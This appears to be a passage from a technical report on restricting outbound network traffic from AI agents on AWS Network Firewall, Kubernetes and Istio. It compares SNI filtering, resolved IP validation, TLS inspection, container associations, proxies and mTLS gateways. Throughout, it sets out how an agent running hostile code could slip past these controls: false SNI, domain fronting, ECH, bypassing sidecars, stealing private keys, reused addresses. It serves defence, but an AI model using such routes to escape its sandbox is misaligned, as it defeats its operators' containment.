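Resolved IP validation makes that comparison. Network Firewall cannot normally inspect the queries that the VPC's resolver handles. For this feature, it uses the resolver's answers to VPCs that have a DNS Firewall rule group to confirm that the resolver returned the address a client is connecting to. The operator turns the check on by adding the resolved domain to what a domain list matches.

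An allowlist that also matches the SNI allows a connection only if the name in the ClientHello is on the list and the resolver returned the destination address for that domain. If the repair agent looks up code.example.com and receives 198.51.100.7, it can connect to that address using that name. A connection using the same name to 203.0.113.9, an unrelated server, fails because the resolver never returned that address for code.example.com. To get past both conditions, the unrelated server's owner would need to change the code host's DNS records or corrupt the resolver's answers.

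AWS's check is similar to the Cilium rule that combines a domain with a server name, but the operator doesn't write a separate address rule and the firewall doesn't have to look anything up when the connection arrives.

The check works differently in a denylist, where a match on either the SNI or the resolved address triggers the rule. This makes sense for blocking, because a client that gives a false server name may still connect to an address that the resolver returned for the forbidden site.

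An allowlist that matches only the resolved domain allows matching traffic but adds no default drop for other traffic, even under default action order. It also matches every protocol, so it would allow all traffic to the code host's address, on any port. For an agent that needs only HTTPS, the operator should include the SNI, which limits the rule to HTTPS, and confirm that the policy has a default drop.

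The "reject" action blocks a connection and sends the client a TCP reset, so a resolved-domain rule with this action applies only to TCP. Other traffic to the same address, including UDP, doesn't match the rule. AWS recommends "deny" for blocking a domain across all protocols.

The check also requires the VPC to have a DNS Firewall rule group and programs to use the VPC's resolver. If a program gets a correct address from another resolver, the firewall may have no record of it and may refuse a legitimate connection. This favors using the resolver that the operator controls, but the refusal can look like an outage to someone who doesn't know about the rule. The firewall's new log fields include one for the expiry of a DNS answer, which suggests that an address can also stop being valid while a program still has it stored.

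Some Availability Zones, the separate groups of data centres within an AWS region, do not support the check. AWS's *Amazon Network Firewall metrics in Amazon CloudWatch* lists separate counters for flows that matched a DNS answer, flows that did not, flows where an error prevented the check, and flows in unsupported zones. An operator should test what the policy does with traffic in the last two groups and set an alarm on both counters. The counter for unmatched flows also rises when the rule's action is "alert", which blocks nothing, so an operator can use that action for a trial run. A rising counter alone therefore doesn't prove that the firewall is stopping connections.

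If DNS Firewall fails, the resolver blocks queries from the VPC by default, according to AWS's *DNS Firewall VPC configuration*. The operator can let them through instead, which keeps agents running but removes the DNS filter until DNS Firewall recovers. Blocking the queries fits better with a default-deny policy for agents.

### Checking the server's certificate

TLS inspection is AWS's term for TLS interception. The firewall holds one encrypted session with the client and another with the server, and it decrypts and re-encrypts everything that passes between them. The client must trust the firewall's certificate authority, or it will reject the certificates the firewall presents. AgentCore's browser can meet this requirement because it accepts additional root certificates, according to AWS's *Control where your AI agents can browse with Chrome enterprise policies* (2026).

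Because the firewall connects to the server as a TLS client, it can read the server's certificate even in TLS 1.3, where a passive observer can't. It checks that the certificate is valid and covers the name in the ClientHello. AWS's *Considerations when working with TLS inspection configurations in Amazon Network Firewall* states that the firewall drops the connection if the names don't match or if the ClientHello contains no name.

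The certificate check doesn't depend on the VPC's resolver, so it stops a false SNI even when the firewall has no DNS record to consult, and it works where resolved IP validation does not. The unrelated server at 203.0.113.9 can't present a valid certificate for code.example.com unless an authority has wrongly issued one or an attacker has taken over the domain or the server's private key.

Inspection exposes the plain text of everything the agent sends, including access credentials, to the firewall. It also breaks some traffic. The firewall cannot decrypt protocols that begin in plain text and switch to TLS partway through, and it drops WebSocket connections (two-way channels kept open between a browser and a server) that run over HTTP/2. Turning inspection on interrupts existing connections that use the addresses and ports the operator has chosen to decrypt.

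TLS inspection also doesn't work on QUIC, a transport protocol that runs over UDP and that many browsers use in place of TCP. The firewall can detect QUIC but not decrypt it. AWS says operators can either configure applications not to use QUIC or write a firewall rule that blocks it. Only the firewall rule is dependable for an agent that runs its own code, because a new program may not use the settings configured for existing ones. Ordinary browsers usually fall back to TCP when QUIC fails, so blocking it should cause little disruption.

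### Holding the connection until the firewall has read the name

Originally, when a client opened a TCP connection under TLS inspection, the firewall immediately opened a matching one to the destination, before the client had sent the ClientHello. The firewall could then reject the server name in the ClientHello, but the destination server had already received a connection.

AWS describes this as a narrow window in which a sophisticated attacker might try to get around exfiltration controls. Little data is at stake, since the client hasn't yet sent a request. But the server's owner still learns from the contact that something inside the network tried to reach the server, and when.

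Session holding, which AWS introduced in September 2025, prevents any traffic from reaching the destination when the policy blocks the requested server name. The firewall accepts the client's TCP connection, then waits for the ClientHello and evaluates the SNI rules before it contacts the destination. AWS expects a noticeable delay only during a surge of new connections.

Session holding works only with TLS inspection. The AgentCore design does not decrypt traffic by default, so the TCP handshake still reaches a blocked destination. According to AWS's *Using session holding with TLS inspection in Amazon Network Firewall*, session holding is off by default in the older "Classic" policies and always on in the "Next Generation" policies, which AWS added to its documentation on November 9, 2026. Session holding is also incompatible with both versions of the "application drop established" default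 action. One of these has been the default for new policies since June, so an operator who wants session holding in a Classic policy has to choose a different default action.

Session holding protects less against a false SNI. If a client connects to an unrelated server but names code.example.com in its ClientHello, the connection passes the SNI rule, and the firewall contacts the server and forwards the ClientHello. The certificate check ends the connection only after the server has replied. An allowlist that also requires the destination address to match DNS should prevent this, because the firewall would check the address before opening the outbound connection. AWS documents session holding and address matching separately, so an operator should test them together.

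The feature also stops the firewall from evaluating HTTP rules for a connection once it passes an SNI rule. AWS therefore recommends using SNI rules to deny names and HTTP rules to handle the rest. If an operator puts code.example.com in an SNI allowlist and expects an HTTP rule to check the decrypted request, the HTTP rule may never run.

### Four connections and three checks

Suppose the policy drops traffic by default and its allowlist contains only code.example.com. As in the Cilium example, code.example.com and files.example.net share a CDN's address, 198.51.100.7. For connections that use ECH, the CDN's public name is cdn.example. The results in the table are inferred from AWS's descriptions, not measured.

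| Connection | SNI only | SNI and resolved address | TLS inspection with certificate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: names the code host, connects to its address and requests it | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the client trusts the firewall's certificate authority |
| False SNI: names the code host but connects to an unrelated server | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| Domain fronting: names the code host but requests files.example.net from the CDN | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed unless another rule checks the decrypted request |
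| ECH: shows cdn.example and encrypts the real name | Blocked unless cdn.example is on the allowlist | Blocked unless cdn.example is on the allowlist and the resolver has returned this address for it | Unsupported; reset if the firewall finds no SNI |

Domain fronting passes the first two checks because the SNI names an allowed site, the address belongs to that site, and the certificate is genuine, since the CDN holds one for the code host. The only mismatch is in the encrypted request, where the Host header names files.example.net. The CDN reads that header after decryption and may deliver the request to files.example.net.

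Like Cilium's combined rule, resolved IP validation still reduces the danger. A hostile program can reach only sites that share an IP address with an allowed domain, and only if the provider accepts domain-fronted requests.

To detect domain fronting, the firewall has to decrypt the session and compare the Host header with the allowlist. On AWS, the operator has to write the HTTP rule so that no SNI rule passes the connection first. HTTP/2 needs its own rules because a rule for the older HTTP protocol does not cover it.

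ECH causes a different problem because it hides the real server name from the firewall. In a post on web filtering for schools, updated in February 2026, AWS warns that modern browsers increasingly use ECH. The firewall needs a readable SNI even when TLS inspection is on, and resets the connection if it can't find one.

That reset may not happen for every ECH connection. The provider's public name, such as cdn.example, is still readable, and a firewall could treat it as an ordinary SNI. It would then allow or block the connection based on whether its domain list permits cdn.example.

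A blocklist can let the forbidden site through. Suppose a school blocks files.example.net by name, but a student's browser shows only cdn.example. That name is not on the blocklist, so an SNI filter allows the connection. Adding the resolved domain to the blocklist could restore the block, because the browser still has to find an address for files.example.net and either condition triggers the rule. The school would then also block every other site at that address, including the code host.

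An allowlist blocks the same connection because cdn.example is not an approved name. This is safer, but it can also block legitimate work. If the repair agent's browser uses ECH to reach code.example.com, the firewall reads only the public name, cdn.example, and drops that connection too. The operator will see cdn.example in the log of blocked connections and may be tempted to approve it. On a plain SNI list, approving it would allow access to every site that the provider serves behind that name.

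Turning ECH off in the agent's browser is a better fix. AWS says that AgentCore's browser accepts Chrome enterprise policies, which the operator can use to manage such settings. Programs that the agent writes can ignore those settings, so the public name should stay off the allowlist regardless. AWS also suggests excluding workloads that use TLS 1.3 from inspection if the resets cause trouble. That would also remove the certificate check, so an agent that may run hostile code could again get through with a false SNI unless the allowlist also requires a resolved address.

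## AWS container associations: tying traffic to a pod by its address

After checking a destination's name, a firewall still has to identify which agent opened the connection. On June 30, 2026, AWS documented a Network Firewall feature for this called container associations. Each association lists the current addresses of chosen containers. The firewall updates the list as containers start and stop, and its rules can match traffic coming from those addresses.

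### From a starting pod to a firewall rule

Suppose the company runs its repair agents and ticket agents on EKS. The operator creates an association for the repair agents, specifying the cluster to watch and filters for the namespace "agents" and the label "role: repair". According to AWS, Network Firewall then subscribes to the cluster's pod start and stop events. It adds a matching pod's address to the list when the pod starts and removes it when the pod stops. The firewall takes only addresses from these events and has no contact with the cluster's own networking. The agent's program plays no part in this, so it can't join the list by claiming in its traffic to be a repair agent.

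AWS's *ContainerAttribute* states that a filter must match a label's key exactly but can use wildcards for its value. Matching is case sensitive, and a pattern has to cover the whole value, so "repair-*" matches "repair-test" but not "old-repair-test". A pod without the label never matches, even if the filter accepts any value. If a rule blocks traffic from the list, a pod with a misspelled label is therefore not blocked. If the rule allows traffic instead, the pod loses access and somebody notices, so it is safer to use these lists to allow traffic and leave the blocking to the policy's default action.

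AWS doesn't say whether a pod has to match all the filters or only one, so an operator who combines a namespace with a label should compare the result with the expected number of pods. AWS reports how many address blocks an association has found and when the firewall last updated it.

As with Cilium's policies, anyone who can set a pod's labels can decide which list it joins. AWS mentions only start and stop events, which suggests that, unlike in Cilium, relabelling a running pod has no effect until the pod restarts. If so, removing a label would not revoke a compromised agent's access, and the operator should delete the pod instead.

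Earlier features were less precise or slower to update. In February 2023, AWS (2023) let firewall rules refer to virtual machines and network interfaces by tag, but many pods can share one machine's interface. Fortinet's *AWS Kubernetes (EKS) SDN connector* describes a firewall that builds address lists from Kubernetes pod names and labels and refreshes them at an interval the operator sets. Reacting to events should be faster than waiting for the next refresh, but a regular refresh can correct a list after the firewall has missed an event. AWS doesn't document whether Network Firewall also checks its lists against the cluster periodically.

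In November 2026, AWS added context-aware rules, which match traffic by the identity of an AWS resource. A rule group can hold 100 sets of up to 1,000 resources each. A pod is an object inside the cluster, not itself an AWS resource, so container associations are probably still the way to select one.

### An allowlist for each group of agents

The firewall accepts rules written for Suricata, an open-source traffic inspection engine. One such rule can set conditions on both the source of a connection and the server name in its ClientHello. To give each group of agents its own allowlist, the operator creates two associations and writes two rules:

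- Allow connections from the repair agents' addresses to port 443 if the server name is code.example.com.
- Allow connections from the ticket agents' addresses to port 443 if the server name is help.example.org.

The policy's default action drops everything else. When a ticket agent tries to reach code.example.com, its address doesn't match the repair agents' rule and the domain name doesn't match the ticket agents' rule, so the firewall drops the connection. The operator doesn't have to edit either rule when a pod moves or restarts because, according to AWS's *Using IP set references in Suricata compatible rule groups*, the firewall automatically updates a rule when an address list it refers to changes.

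AWS's example of a container rule only logs TCP traffic from a list of containers. The two rules above are inferred from what the rule language allows, so an operator should test them with both agents. The operator should also remove code.example.com from any general domain list in the same policy, since that list could let the ticket agents reach it too. The source condition doesn't fix the weaknesses of a plain SNI check.

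### Three pods on one machine

This works only if traffic reaches the firewall with the pod's own address. Suppose three pods run on one node (a machine in the cluster) with the address 10.0.1.10. One runs a repair agent, one a ticket agent and one a program that writes nightly reports. All three try to connect to code.example.com, but only the repair agents' rule allows that name.

| Pod | Pod's address | Source the firewall sees without source NAT | Result | Source the firewall sees with source NAT on the node | Result |
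|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair agent | 10.0.1.21 | 10.0.1.21 | Allowed | 10.0.1.10 | Dropped |
| Ticket agent | 10.0.1.22 | 10.0.1.22 | Dropped | 10.0.1.10 | Dropped |
| Nightly reports | 10.0.1.23 | 10.0.1.23 | Dropped | 10.0.1.10 | Dropped |

With source NAT, all three connections appear to come from the node's address, 10.0.1.10. The list contains the repair agent's address, 10.0.1.21, but not the node's, so the rule doesn't match even the repair agent's traffic. AWS therefore tells EKS customers to turn source NAT off.

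An allow rule that never matches is safe at first, because it lets nothing through. But the obvious way to get the repair agent working again is to allow the node's address, 10.0.1.10, which would give the ticket agent and the reporting program the same access. A rule that blocks the ticket agents' addresses would not stop their traffic, because it would never match packets that carry the node's address.

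Amazon's network plugin performs source NAT on the node by default, according to *Who's Calling the Internet?*, a practitioner's guide to tracing unexplained traffic from EKS clusters. A setting called external SNAT turns it off and leaves the translation to a NAT gateway further along the route. The guide adds that this doesn't work with overlay networks, which give pods addresses from a separate private range and translate them at the node.

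Traffic also has to pass through the firewall before the NAT gateway, the reverse of the order in AWS's AgentCore design. Otherwise no container rule would match, even with source NAT turned off on every node.

### Documented limits

Container associations also cover Amazon Elastic Container Service (ECS), Amazon's system for running containers, in which the unit is a task instead of a pod. AWS supports only tasks in "awsvpc" network mode, which gives each task its own network interface. In the unsupported bridge and host modes, tasks use the machine's network connection.

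Filters are much weaker on ECS than on EKS because ECS filters select by attributes of the machine. AWS's example selects c5.xlarge machines. Two agents on the same machine therefore end up in the same list, and to separate them the operator has to put each group of agents on its own machines.

Filters can't separate agents on Fargate, Amazon's service for running containers without managing machines. Fargate tasks have no machine attributes, so an association with filters excludes them. Without filters, the association includes every task in the cluster. A company that runs both agents on Fargate would need a separate cluster for each.

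The cluster and the association must be in the same account and Region, as AWS's *ContainerMonitoringConfiguration* notes. This requirement is awkward for a company that runs one shared firewall in a central account and its agents in other accounts. AWS's chapter on container associations describes no way to share an association between accounts.

An account can have up to 100 associations in each Region, and AWS can raise that quota on request. An association can have at most five monitoring configurations, each for one cluster, and a rule group can refer to at most 30 associations. Both of these limits are fixed. These quotas are enough for a company with a few kinds of agent, but a provider that wants a separate allowlist for each of 500 customers, with one association per customer, would need a higher association quota and at least 17 rule groups.

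A rule group also can't refer to both container associations and ordinary address lists. An operator who uses a container association to let repair agents reach a provider would have to write the provider's addresses into the rule by hand instead of pointing to a maintained list.

### What a source address can prove

A packet matches the repair agents' list when it carries an address that, according to the firewall's latest record, belongs to a repair agent's pod. For several reasons, a match does not prove that a repair agent sent the packet.

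A new pod can try to connect before the firewall has received its start event and updated the rules, and AWS gives no figure for this delay. Under default deny, the firewall would drop the connection. With the "drop established" actions, the TCP connection would open and then stall, which looks more like a fault at the code host than a policy decision. A sandbox that runs for only a few seconds might finish before the firewall added its address to the list. The operator can have the agent retry, or delay its first task until a test connection succeeds.

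A delay when a pod stops is more dangerous because Kubernetes reuses addresses. Suppose the repair agent's pod stops at 10:00:00 and frees 10.0.1.21. Three seconds later a ticket agent's pod starts and receives that address. If the firewall doesn't remove the address from the repair agents' list until 10:00:08, the ticket agent can reach the code host for five seconds. These times are invented, and AWS documents neither the real delay nor how the firewall handles a reused address. An operator can measure the delay by stopping a pod and watching the association's address count. Giving each group of agents its own address range would remove the problem, because only agents in the same group could reuse a freed address. Some network plugins can also wait before reusing a freed address.

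Existing connections may stay open after the address list changes. AWS notes that once a packet matches a rule that passes traffic, Suricata doesn't scan the rest of that connection. Tutorials Dojo's *aws network firewall*, a study guide, likewise says that changes to rules of this type apply only to new connections. A change to an address list probably works the same way. This rarely matters when a pod stops, since its connections end with it, but it matters if the operator narrows a filter while an agent is still running. Since March 2025, AWS has let operators flush connections from the firewall's state table, though deleting the pod is simpler.

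A program could also try to send packets with a neighbour's address. This would be of little use for HTTPS, because the replies would go to the neighbour and the TCP connection would never open. As an extra precaution, operators can remove the container's permission to build raw packets, which few agents need.

Pods that use the host machine's network are a less obvious risk. AWS rules out host networking for ECS tasks but doesn't discuss it for EKS pods. If such a pod carried the label "role: repair", the firewall might add the node's address to the repair agents' list. Every other pod that used that address would then match that list. An admission policy that forbids host networking for agents' pods would prevent this.

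Better timing doesn't help with containers that share a pod, because they also share its address. Suppose the repair agent's pod also contains a helper that sends logs to logs.example.net. Traffic from both containers comes from 10.0.1.21, so the firewall has to allow both code.example.com and logs.example.net for that address. The agent can then send data to the log service, and the helper can reach the code host. To give the containers different allowlists, the operator has to put them in different pods.

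### Finding the pod afterwards

When source NAT is off, the firewall's log shows the pod's address with each blocked connection. An investigator still has to find out which pod held that address at the time. Kubernetes' ordinary listing shows only current addresses, and an hour later the same address may belong to a different agent's pod. The operator should therefore keep a timestamped record of which pod held which address.

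*Who's Calling the Internet?* grew out of a security review that found connections to outside addresses nobody could link to a known service. Its solution is to record traffic at the NAT gateway's network interface, where the logs can include each packet's original source address. By default, the logs group traffic into periods of up to ten minutes, which the operator can shorten to one minute. For ECS, the logs can also name the workload, because AWS added the service and cluster names to the available fields (*Amazon Virtual Private Cloud (VPC) flow logs extends support for Amazon Elastic*, 2024).

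DNS logs are less useful for attribution. Pods on EKS send their lookups to the cluster's DNS server, which forwards them to the VPC's resolver, so the resolver logs the DNS server as the source of nearly every query. The guide uses the resolver's logs only to match outside addresses to domain names. The cluster's DNS server can log each pod's address with the name it looked up, but the guide warns that this has made DNS servers run out of memory and crash in busy clusters.

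The same forwarding probably limits DNS Firewall and resolved IP validation. If the resolver can't distinguish the two agents, it can't give them different lists of permitted lookups. A lookup by the repair agent may also validate a later connection by the ticket agent to the same address. Only the source condition in the firewall rule would then keep the two agents' access separate.

### Moving five agents' proxies out of their pods

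Waldrep develops Pipelock, a proxy that scans agents' traffic. In *Per-Pod NetworkPolicy in Practice*, Waldrep describes running five agents, each with a copy of Pipelock in a second container in the same pod. The agent should have had no direct internet access, but the proxy needed access to forward the agent's requests. A NetworkPolicy applies to a whole pod, so it could only block both containers or allow both.

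The pods therefore had wide internet access, and a setting directed the agent's programs to the proxy. Any program that didn't apply the setting could connect to the internet without the proxy.

Waldrep moved each proxy into a separate pod with its own policy, which lets the proxy's pod reach the internet on ports 80 and 443. The agent's pod can reach only its proxy, so a program that ignores the proxy setting can no longer reach the internet. The move took about a working day. The first agent took four hours, and the fourth took less than one.

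Much of that time went to connections that nobody had thought of as the agent's. Several pods ran a setup container that downloaded Pipelock from GitHub before the agent started. Setup containers share the pod's network, so the download failed as soon as the new policy took effect. Waldrep replaced the download with a copy from the container image the proxy already used.

One agent also relied on a browser tool that stopped working when Pipelock decrypted its traffic. Waldrep gave the tool its own pod with direct internet access. Pipelock still scans the web addresses that the agent passes to the tool, but no longer inspects the tool's own traffic. A container association for the tool's pod, combined with an SNI rule, could at least limit which domains the tool reaches, without decrypting its traffic.

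Two of the agents shared a namespace but needed separate identities, and a Pipelock proxy has only one default identity. Waldrep chose to run a separate proxy for each agent, using about 50 MiB of memory apiece, rather than use a feature of Pipelock's paid version that tells agents apart by their pods' addresses. With a dedicated proxy, an agent's identity does not depend on an up-to-date list of addresses, as long as the NetworkPolicy stops each agent from reaching the other's proxy.

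Dedicated proxies would also work with AWS's firewall. A proxy opens its own connection to the destination, so traffic reaches the firewall with the proxy's address instead of the agent's, as it would after source NAT. The operator would therefore have to build the container association from the proxies' labels. If both agents shared a proxy, the firewall could not tell them apart, and the proxy would have to enforce their separate allowlists.

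Waldrep is a developer writing about using his own product, and the only attacks he reports, real or simulated, are a set of tests for ways around the proxy. He ran all of these tests on the first agent but only some on the other four, and says he would run the full set on every agent next time. The case for separate pods doesn't depend on the results, because it follows from how Kubernetes assigns addresses and applies policies. The results do matter for judging whether each agent's policy was correct, and four of the five policies were only partly tested.

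## Istio egress gateways: tying traffic to a certificate

A certificate can identify a workload whatever its address, whereas an address identifies a pod only until a device translates it or Kubernetes gives it to another pod. Istio is open-source software for running a service mesh, a layer of proxies that carries and encrypts the traffic between a cluster's workloads. Istio gives each workload a certificate that names its service account. An operator can then send outbound connections through an egress gateway, a proxy at the edge of the mesh. The gateway allows or refuses each connection according to the account in the certificate and the host name in the agent's own TLS handshake.

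### How a pod gets its certificate

In Istio's original design, each pod has a sidecar, an extra container that runs the Envoy proxy. When the pod starts, the sidecar creates a private key and requests a certificate from istiod, Istio's control server. The request includes a token that Kubernetes issued for the pod's service account. According to Istio's *Security Model*, istiod has Kubernetes verify the token and issues a certificate only for the identity that the token proves.

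The certificate contains a name in the format of SPIFFE, an open standard for workload identity. If the repair agent runs under the account "repair" in the namespace "agents", its name is `spiffe://cluster.local/ns/agents/sa/repair`. Here `cluster.local` is the trust domain, which covers all the workloads that share a certificate authority. Certificates are short-lived, and the proxy renews them without the agent's involvement.

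In ordinary TLS, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, the client also presents a certificate and signs part of the handshake with its private key. The signature is valid only for that handshake, so a program that copied the certificate but not the key can't impersonate the client. When the sidecar connects to the gateway this way, the gateway can identify which account the connection comes from.

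### Two accounts and four Wikipedias

Istio's *SNI Monitoring and Policies for TLS Egress Traffic*, a page with log entries from January 2019, demonstrates a policy that limits which server names each service account can reach. The operator runs two copies of a small test program, one under the service account sleep-us and the other under sleep-canada. The policy lets sleep-us reach the English and Spanish versions of Wikipedia, and lets sleep-canada reach the English and French versions.

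Before the policy is in force, sleep-us can fetch the English, German, Spanish and French main pages. The gateway's log records the server name and the account for each request. It lists the gateway as the source workload but sleep-us as the account, because the account comes from the certificate and not from the last machine to handle the packets. Under the policy, sleep-us can fetch only the English and Spanish pages, and sleep-canada only the English and French ones.

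Address rules could not have produced this result. Istio's *Egress using Wildcard Hosts* explains that any of Wikipedia's servers can serve every language edition, so the gateway needs the SNI to tell the editions apart. Like the Git test in the Agent Sandbox demonstration, this test uses a cooperative program that sends each site's true name.

### What replaced the old method

The 2019 example no longer works on current versions of Istio. It relied on Mixer, a policy and logging component that Istio has since removed, and on a second proxy, Nginx, inside the gateway. At the time, Envoy could not forward a connection to a host the operator had not configured in advance, so it handed connections to Nginx, which read the SNI and connected to the site it named. *Routing egress traffic to wildcard destinations* (Huszty, 2023) says that Istio's documentation dropped this design after version 1.13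 because the project did not officially support it. Version 1.20 then removed a function the design needed.

Istio's current Wikipedia example uses "passthrough" instead, in which the gateway forwards the program's TLS connection without taking part in the encryption. The gateway can read the SNI but receives no certificate from the sidecar. Google Cloud's *Best Practices for using Cloud Service Mesh egress gateways on GKE clusters*, which covers a managed mesh based on Istio, warns that a passthrough gateway can't apply rules based on the workload's identity. An operator who follows the current example can therefore restrict the mesh to Wikipedia but can't limit the two accounts to different editions.

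Huszty, an engineer at IBM, restores the certificate by putting one TLS session inside another:

1. The program starts a TLS session with en.wikipedia.org, and the sidecar intercepts the connection and reads the SNI.
2. If the name matches *.wikipedia.org, the sidecar opens a mutual TLS session to the gateway, presents the pod's certificate and sends the program's traffic through that session.
3. The gateway decrypts the outer session, reads the SNI in the program's ClientHello and checks it against its own list.
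4. The gateway looks up the address for that name, connects to it and forwards the program's session, which stays encrypted all the way to Wikipedia.

Because the gateway looks up the address itself, a false SNI can't take the connection to an unrelated server. If a program names en.wikipedia.org but tries to connect to another machine, the gateway still sends the traffic to Wikipedia. This depends on a trustworthy DNS resolver, but unlike AWS's resolved IP validation, it doesn't require a record of earlier lookups. The gateway can't detect domain fronting, because it never decrypts the inner session.

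Huszty's configuration admits any workload in the mesh and applies the same list of names to all of them. Giving each account its own list is hard because the gateway identifies the account and the site at different stages. In his logs, the entry for the outer session contains an internal name for the gateway instead of the Wikipedia name, and the entry for the inner session contains en.wikipedia.org but doesn't show which pod connected.

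An operator could configure the sidecar to put the site's name in the outer handshake too, so that one gateway rule can match both the account and the name. But a compromised sidecar could then name the Spanish Wikipedia in the outer handshake and the French one in the inner, so the gateway would have to compare the two names. The old design seems to have had a similar problem, since an archived version of Istio's *Egress using Wildcard Hosts* adds a filter to the gateway "to prevent it from being deceived". A simpler solution is to run a separate gateway for each account. One would accept only sleep-us certificates and forward only to the English and Spanish sites, and the other would do the same for sleep-canada and its two sites. This requires an extra gateway for every group of agents that needs its own list.

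Google Cloud instead recommends that programs send plain HTTP, which the sidecar encrypts on the way to the gateway. The gateway can then read the whole request before it opens its own TLS session to the site. In Google Cloud's example, one team's namespace may reach example.com, while another's may reach only one path on httpbin.org. The approach doesn't work for a program that starts TLS itself, because the gateway adds a second layer of encryption that the site doesn't expect. Git and most package managers use HTTPS by default, so many of a coding agent's tools would need changes.

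Istio's *Simplifying Egress Routing to Wildcard Destinations* describes a simpler way to reach wildcard domains, introduced in Istio 1.30. The sidecar reads the SNI, looks up the name and connects directly to the site, which avoids the extra network hop and the second layer of encryption. However, no gateway checks the account, and the only check on the name happens inside the agent's own pod. According to Istio's 1.30 release notes, a client can also put a false name in the SNI as long as that name matches the wildcard. This method is useful for managing ordinary services, but it can't contain an agent that may run hostile code.

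### Ambient mode

Istio's newer ambient mode runs a proxy called ztunnel on each node instead of using sidecars. Ztunnel holds the keys and certificates for all of that node's pods in the mesh and carries their traffic. The operator can add a waypoint, a separate proxy that applies more detailed rules, and use it as an egress gateway.

Ambient Mesh's *Controlling mesh egress* gives an example with httpbin.org, a public site for testing web requests. The operator registers the site in a ServiceEntry object and attaches the entry to a waypoint. When a pod looks up httpbin.org, Istio returns a placeholder address beginning 240.240, and ztunnel sends connections for that address to the waypoint over mutual TLS. The log records the SPIFFE names of the calling workload and the waypoint. A policy allows the "admin" account to send any request and every other account to fetch only one path. In the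 test, the waypoint refused another account's attempt to post data and accepted the same request from admin.

That example uses plain HTTP, but Istio also documents entries for TLS traffic. To reproduce the Wikipedia policy, an operator could register the three permitted language editions separately and list the permitted accounts for each: both accounts for English, only sleep-us for Spanish, and only sleep-canada for French. The program could keep its own TLS session, because ztunnel supplies the certificate in a separate one. This design is an inference from Istio's separate examples, so an operator should test it and confirm that the waypoint checks the name in the ClientHello as well as the entry the pod connected to. Both checks are needed because Wikipedia's servers answer for every language.

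Wildcard entries need a recent version of Istio. Ambient Mesh's guide, written for an older version, says that waypoints don't support them. Istio 1.30 fixed a bug that prevented waypoints from routing by SNI for wildcard entries with only TLS ports.

### What a certificate adds to an address or a label

The gateway reads the account from the handshake rather than the packet's source address, so source NAT between the pod and the gateway makes no difference. Address reuse doesn't matter either, because the gateway keeps no list of addresses that could be out of date. If a ticket agent is assigned an address that a repair agent used before, its proxy still presents the ticket agent's certificate from the first connection.

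Kubernetes also doesn't allow changes to a running pod's service account, whereas anyone with the right permission can edit its labels. But anyone who can create pods in a namespace can give them any service account in that namespace. The company should therefore put the repair agent and the ticket agent in different namespaces and limit who can create pods in each. It also has to protect istiod, which can issue a certificate for any identity.

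Even when a certificate is valid, a gateway can admit the wrong account if it matches the name in the certificate incorrectly. Before version 1.30, Istio treated some characters in a policy's account and namespace names as pattern symbols, so a rule could match an account the operator had not listed. Because a dot in such a pattern stands for any character, a rule for "repair.bot" might also have admitted "repair-bot". Operators should install the fix and can further reduce the risk by using full, exact names.

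When a log records the account, an investigator doesn't have to find out which pod held an address at the time. The log in the 2019 example recorded it. The log format in Huszty's configuration records the pod's address but not its account, so an operator has to add the name from the certificate.

### Making the gateway the only way out

These checks apply only to traffic that reaches the gateway. Istio's *Egress Gateways* warns that Istio "cannot securely enforce" that all outbound traffic uses the gateway, because a program that bypasses its sidecar can connect directly to the outside. Huszty's test shows that even a cooperative program's traffic can miss the gateway. He sent two requests to Wikipedia, which went through the gateway, and one to IBM Cloud, which was not on the gateway's list. The IBM Cloud request went straight from the pod to the internet and succeeded. Huszty had left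 direct access open for the test and says a production system would normally block it.

Istio's REGISTRY_ONLY setting makes sidecars block traffic to destinations the operator hasn't registered. Istio's *Security Best Practices* describes the setting as "best-effort" and says people commonly mistake it for a security policy. It helps operators find accidental dependencies, but the sidecar enforces it, so it fails if a program bypasses the sidecar. Sidecars also capture only TCP traffic, so they miss anything sent over UDP, including QUIC.

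The remedy is a network rule outside the pod. In Istio's example, a pod with no sidecar can at first fetch a page from edition.cnn.com directly. The operator then applies a NetworkPolicy that allows connections only to the cluster's DNS service, Istio's control server and the gateway, and the same request times out. When the operator adds a sidecar and routes the traffic through the gateway, the request succeeds again. The NetworkPolicy is still in force, so the traffic must have left through the gateway.

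The sample policy is too broad for untrusted agents because it allows connections to every pod, on any port, in the namespaces that contain the control server and the gateway. One version of the example puts the gateway in the "default" namespace, where operators often run other programs. If one of those programs forwards requests to the internet, an agent could bypass the gateway through it. The policy should select the gateway's own pods and port.

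Google Cloud adds a firewall that doesn't depend on Kubernetes. It runs the gateways on their own group of nodes, keeps other pods off them, and lets only those nodes reach outside hosts, on ports 80 and 443. The firewall therefore blocks an agent even if it bypasses both its sidecar and the NetworkPolicy. According to Istio, a new network policy may not affect existing connections, so operators may need to restart the proxies after applying it.

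### Where the private key is kept

A sidecar runs in the same pod as the agent, and Istio describes the security boundary between them as "minimal". The agent may be able to remove the rules that redirect its traffic, or to change or replace the sidecar. According to Istio's security model, a compromised agent can also extract the sidecar's private key, which lets another workload impersonate the agent. Operators should therefore assume that anyone who controls the agent also controls its sidecar.

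Hostile code that steals the key from the repair agent's pod gains little while it stays there, because the sidecar already sends the pod's traffic under the repair agent's identity. But if the key reaches the ticket agent, for example through shared storage, the ticket agent could present the repair agent's certificate and reach the code host until the certificate expires. The gateway therefore needs its own list of permitted names. Huszty recommends that both the sidecar and the gateway check names, so that even a compromised pod can reach only permitted sites.

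Ambient mode suits agents better because ztunnel runs in a separate pod and the agent's pod never holds the key. Code in the agent's pod can still send requests under the agent's identity, but it can't copy the key and use that identity from somewhere else. But each ztunnel holds the keys of every mesh pod on its node, so an attacker who compromises one can impersonate all of those workloads. The attacker can't impersonate workloads on other nodes, because istiod won't issue certificates to a ztunnel for accounts that have no pod on its node. A company could therefore run agents that execute untrusted code on different nodes from its most sensitive workloads.

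Ambient mode still needs the network rule. Ambient Mesh's guide warns that a workload could opt out of the mesh and bypass its egress policies, and recommends using NetworkPolicies alongside them.

### Agents that share an account

The certificate names a service account, not a pod. If the company runs twenty repair agents under one account, the gateway can't tell them apart. It also can't distinguish an agent from the scripts the agent writes when both run in one pod.

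The usual solution is to create more accounts. Podala Narasimha recommends one for each agent and one for each class of tool server. A company that serves many customers may find it easier to manage a namespace for each customer, because a gateway rule can match every account in a namespace.

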